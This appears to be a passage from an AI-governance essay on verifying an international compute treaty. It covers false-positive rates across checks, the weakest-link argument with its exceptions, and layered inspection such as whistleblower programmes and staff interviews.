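False positives, however, add up across the four checks, because a compliant state has to go through all of them. If each check has an independent 1% false-positive rate, the state has a 3.9% chance of at least one false flag. Strengthening the checks that are already good can therefore add false accusations without catching more violators.

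Baker and colleagues mention two exceptions to the weakest-link argument. A state might avoid the least-watched route if it is too expensive, as building a large hidden data centre might be. It might also split a violation across several routes, with each part too small to set off an alarm, which could make detection more or less likely. To guard against such splitting, they suggest a lower threshold for each route, such as half the treaty's overall limit.

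Inspectors can also cover each route more than once. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. If three independent layers each missed half of all hidden data centres, 12.5% would escape all three. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the people who know about the violation, so a state that told only a few loyal and well-trained employees could defeat both.
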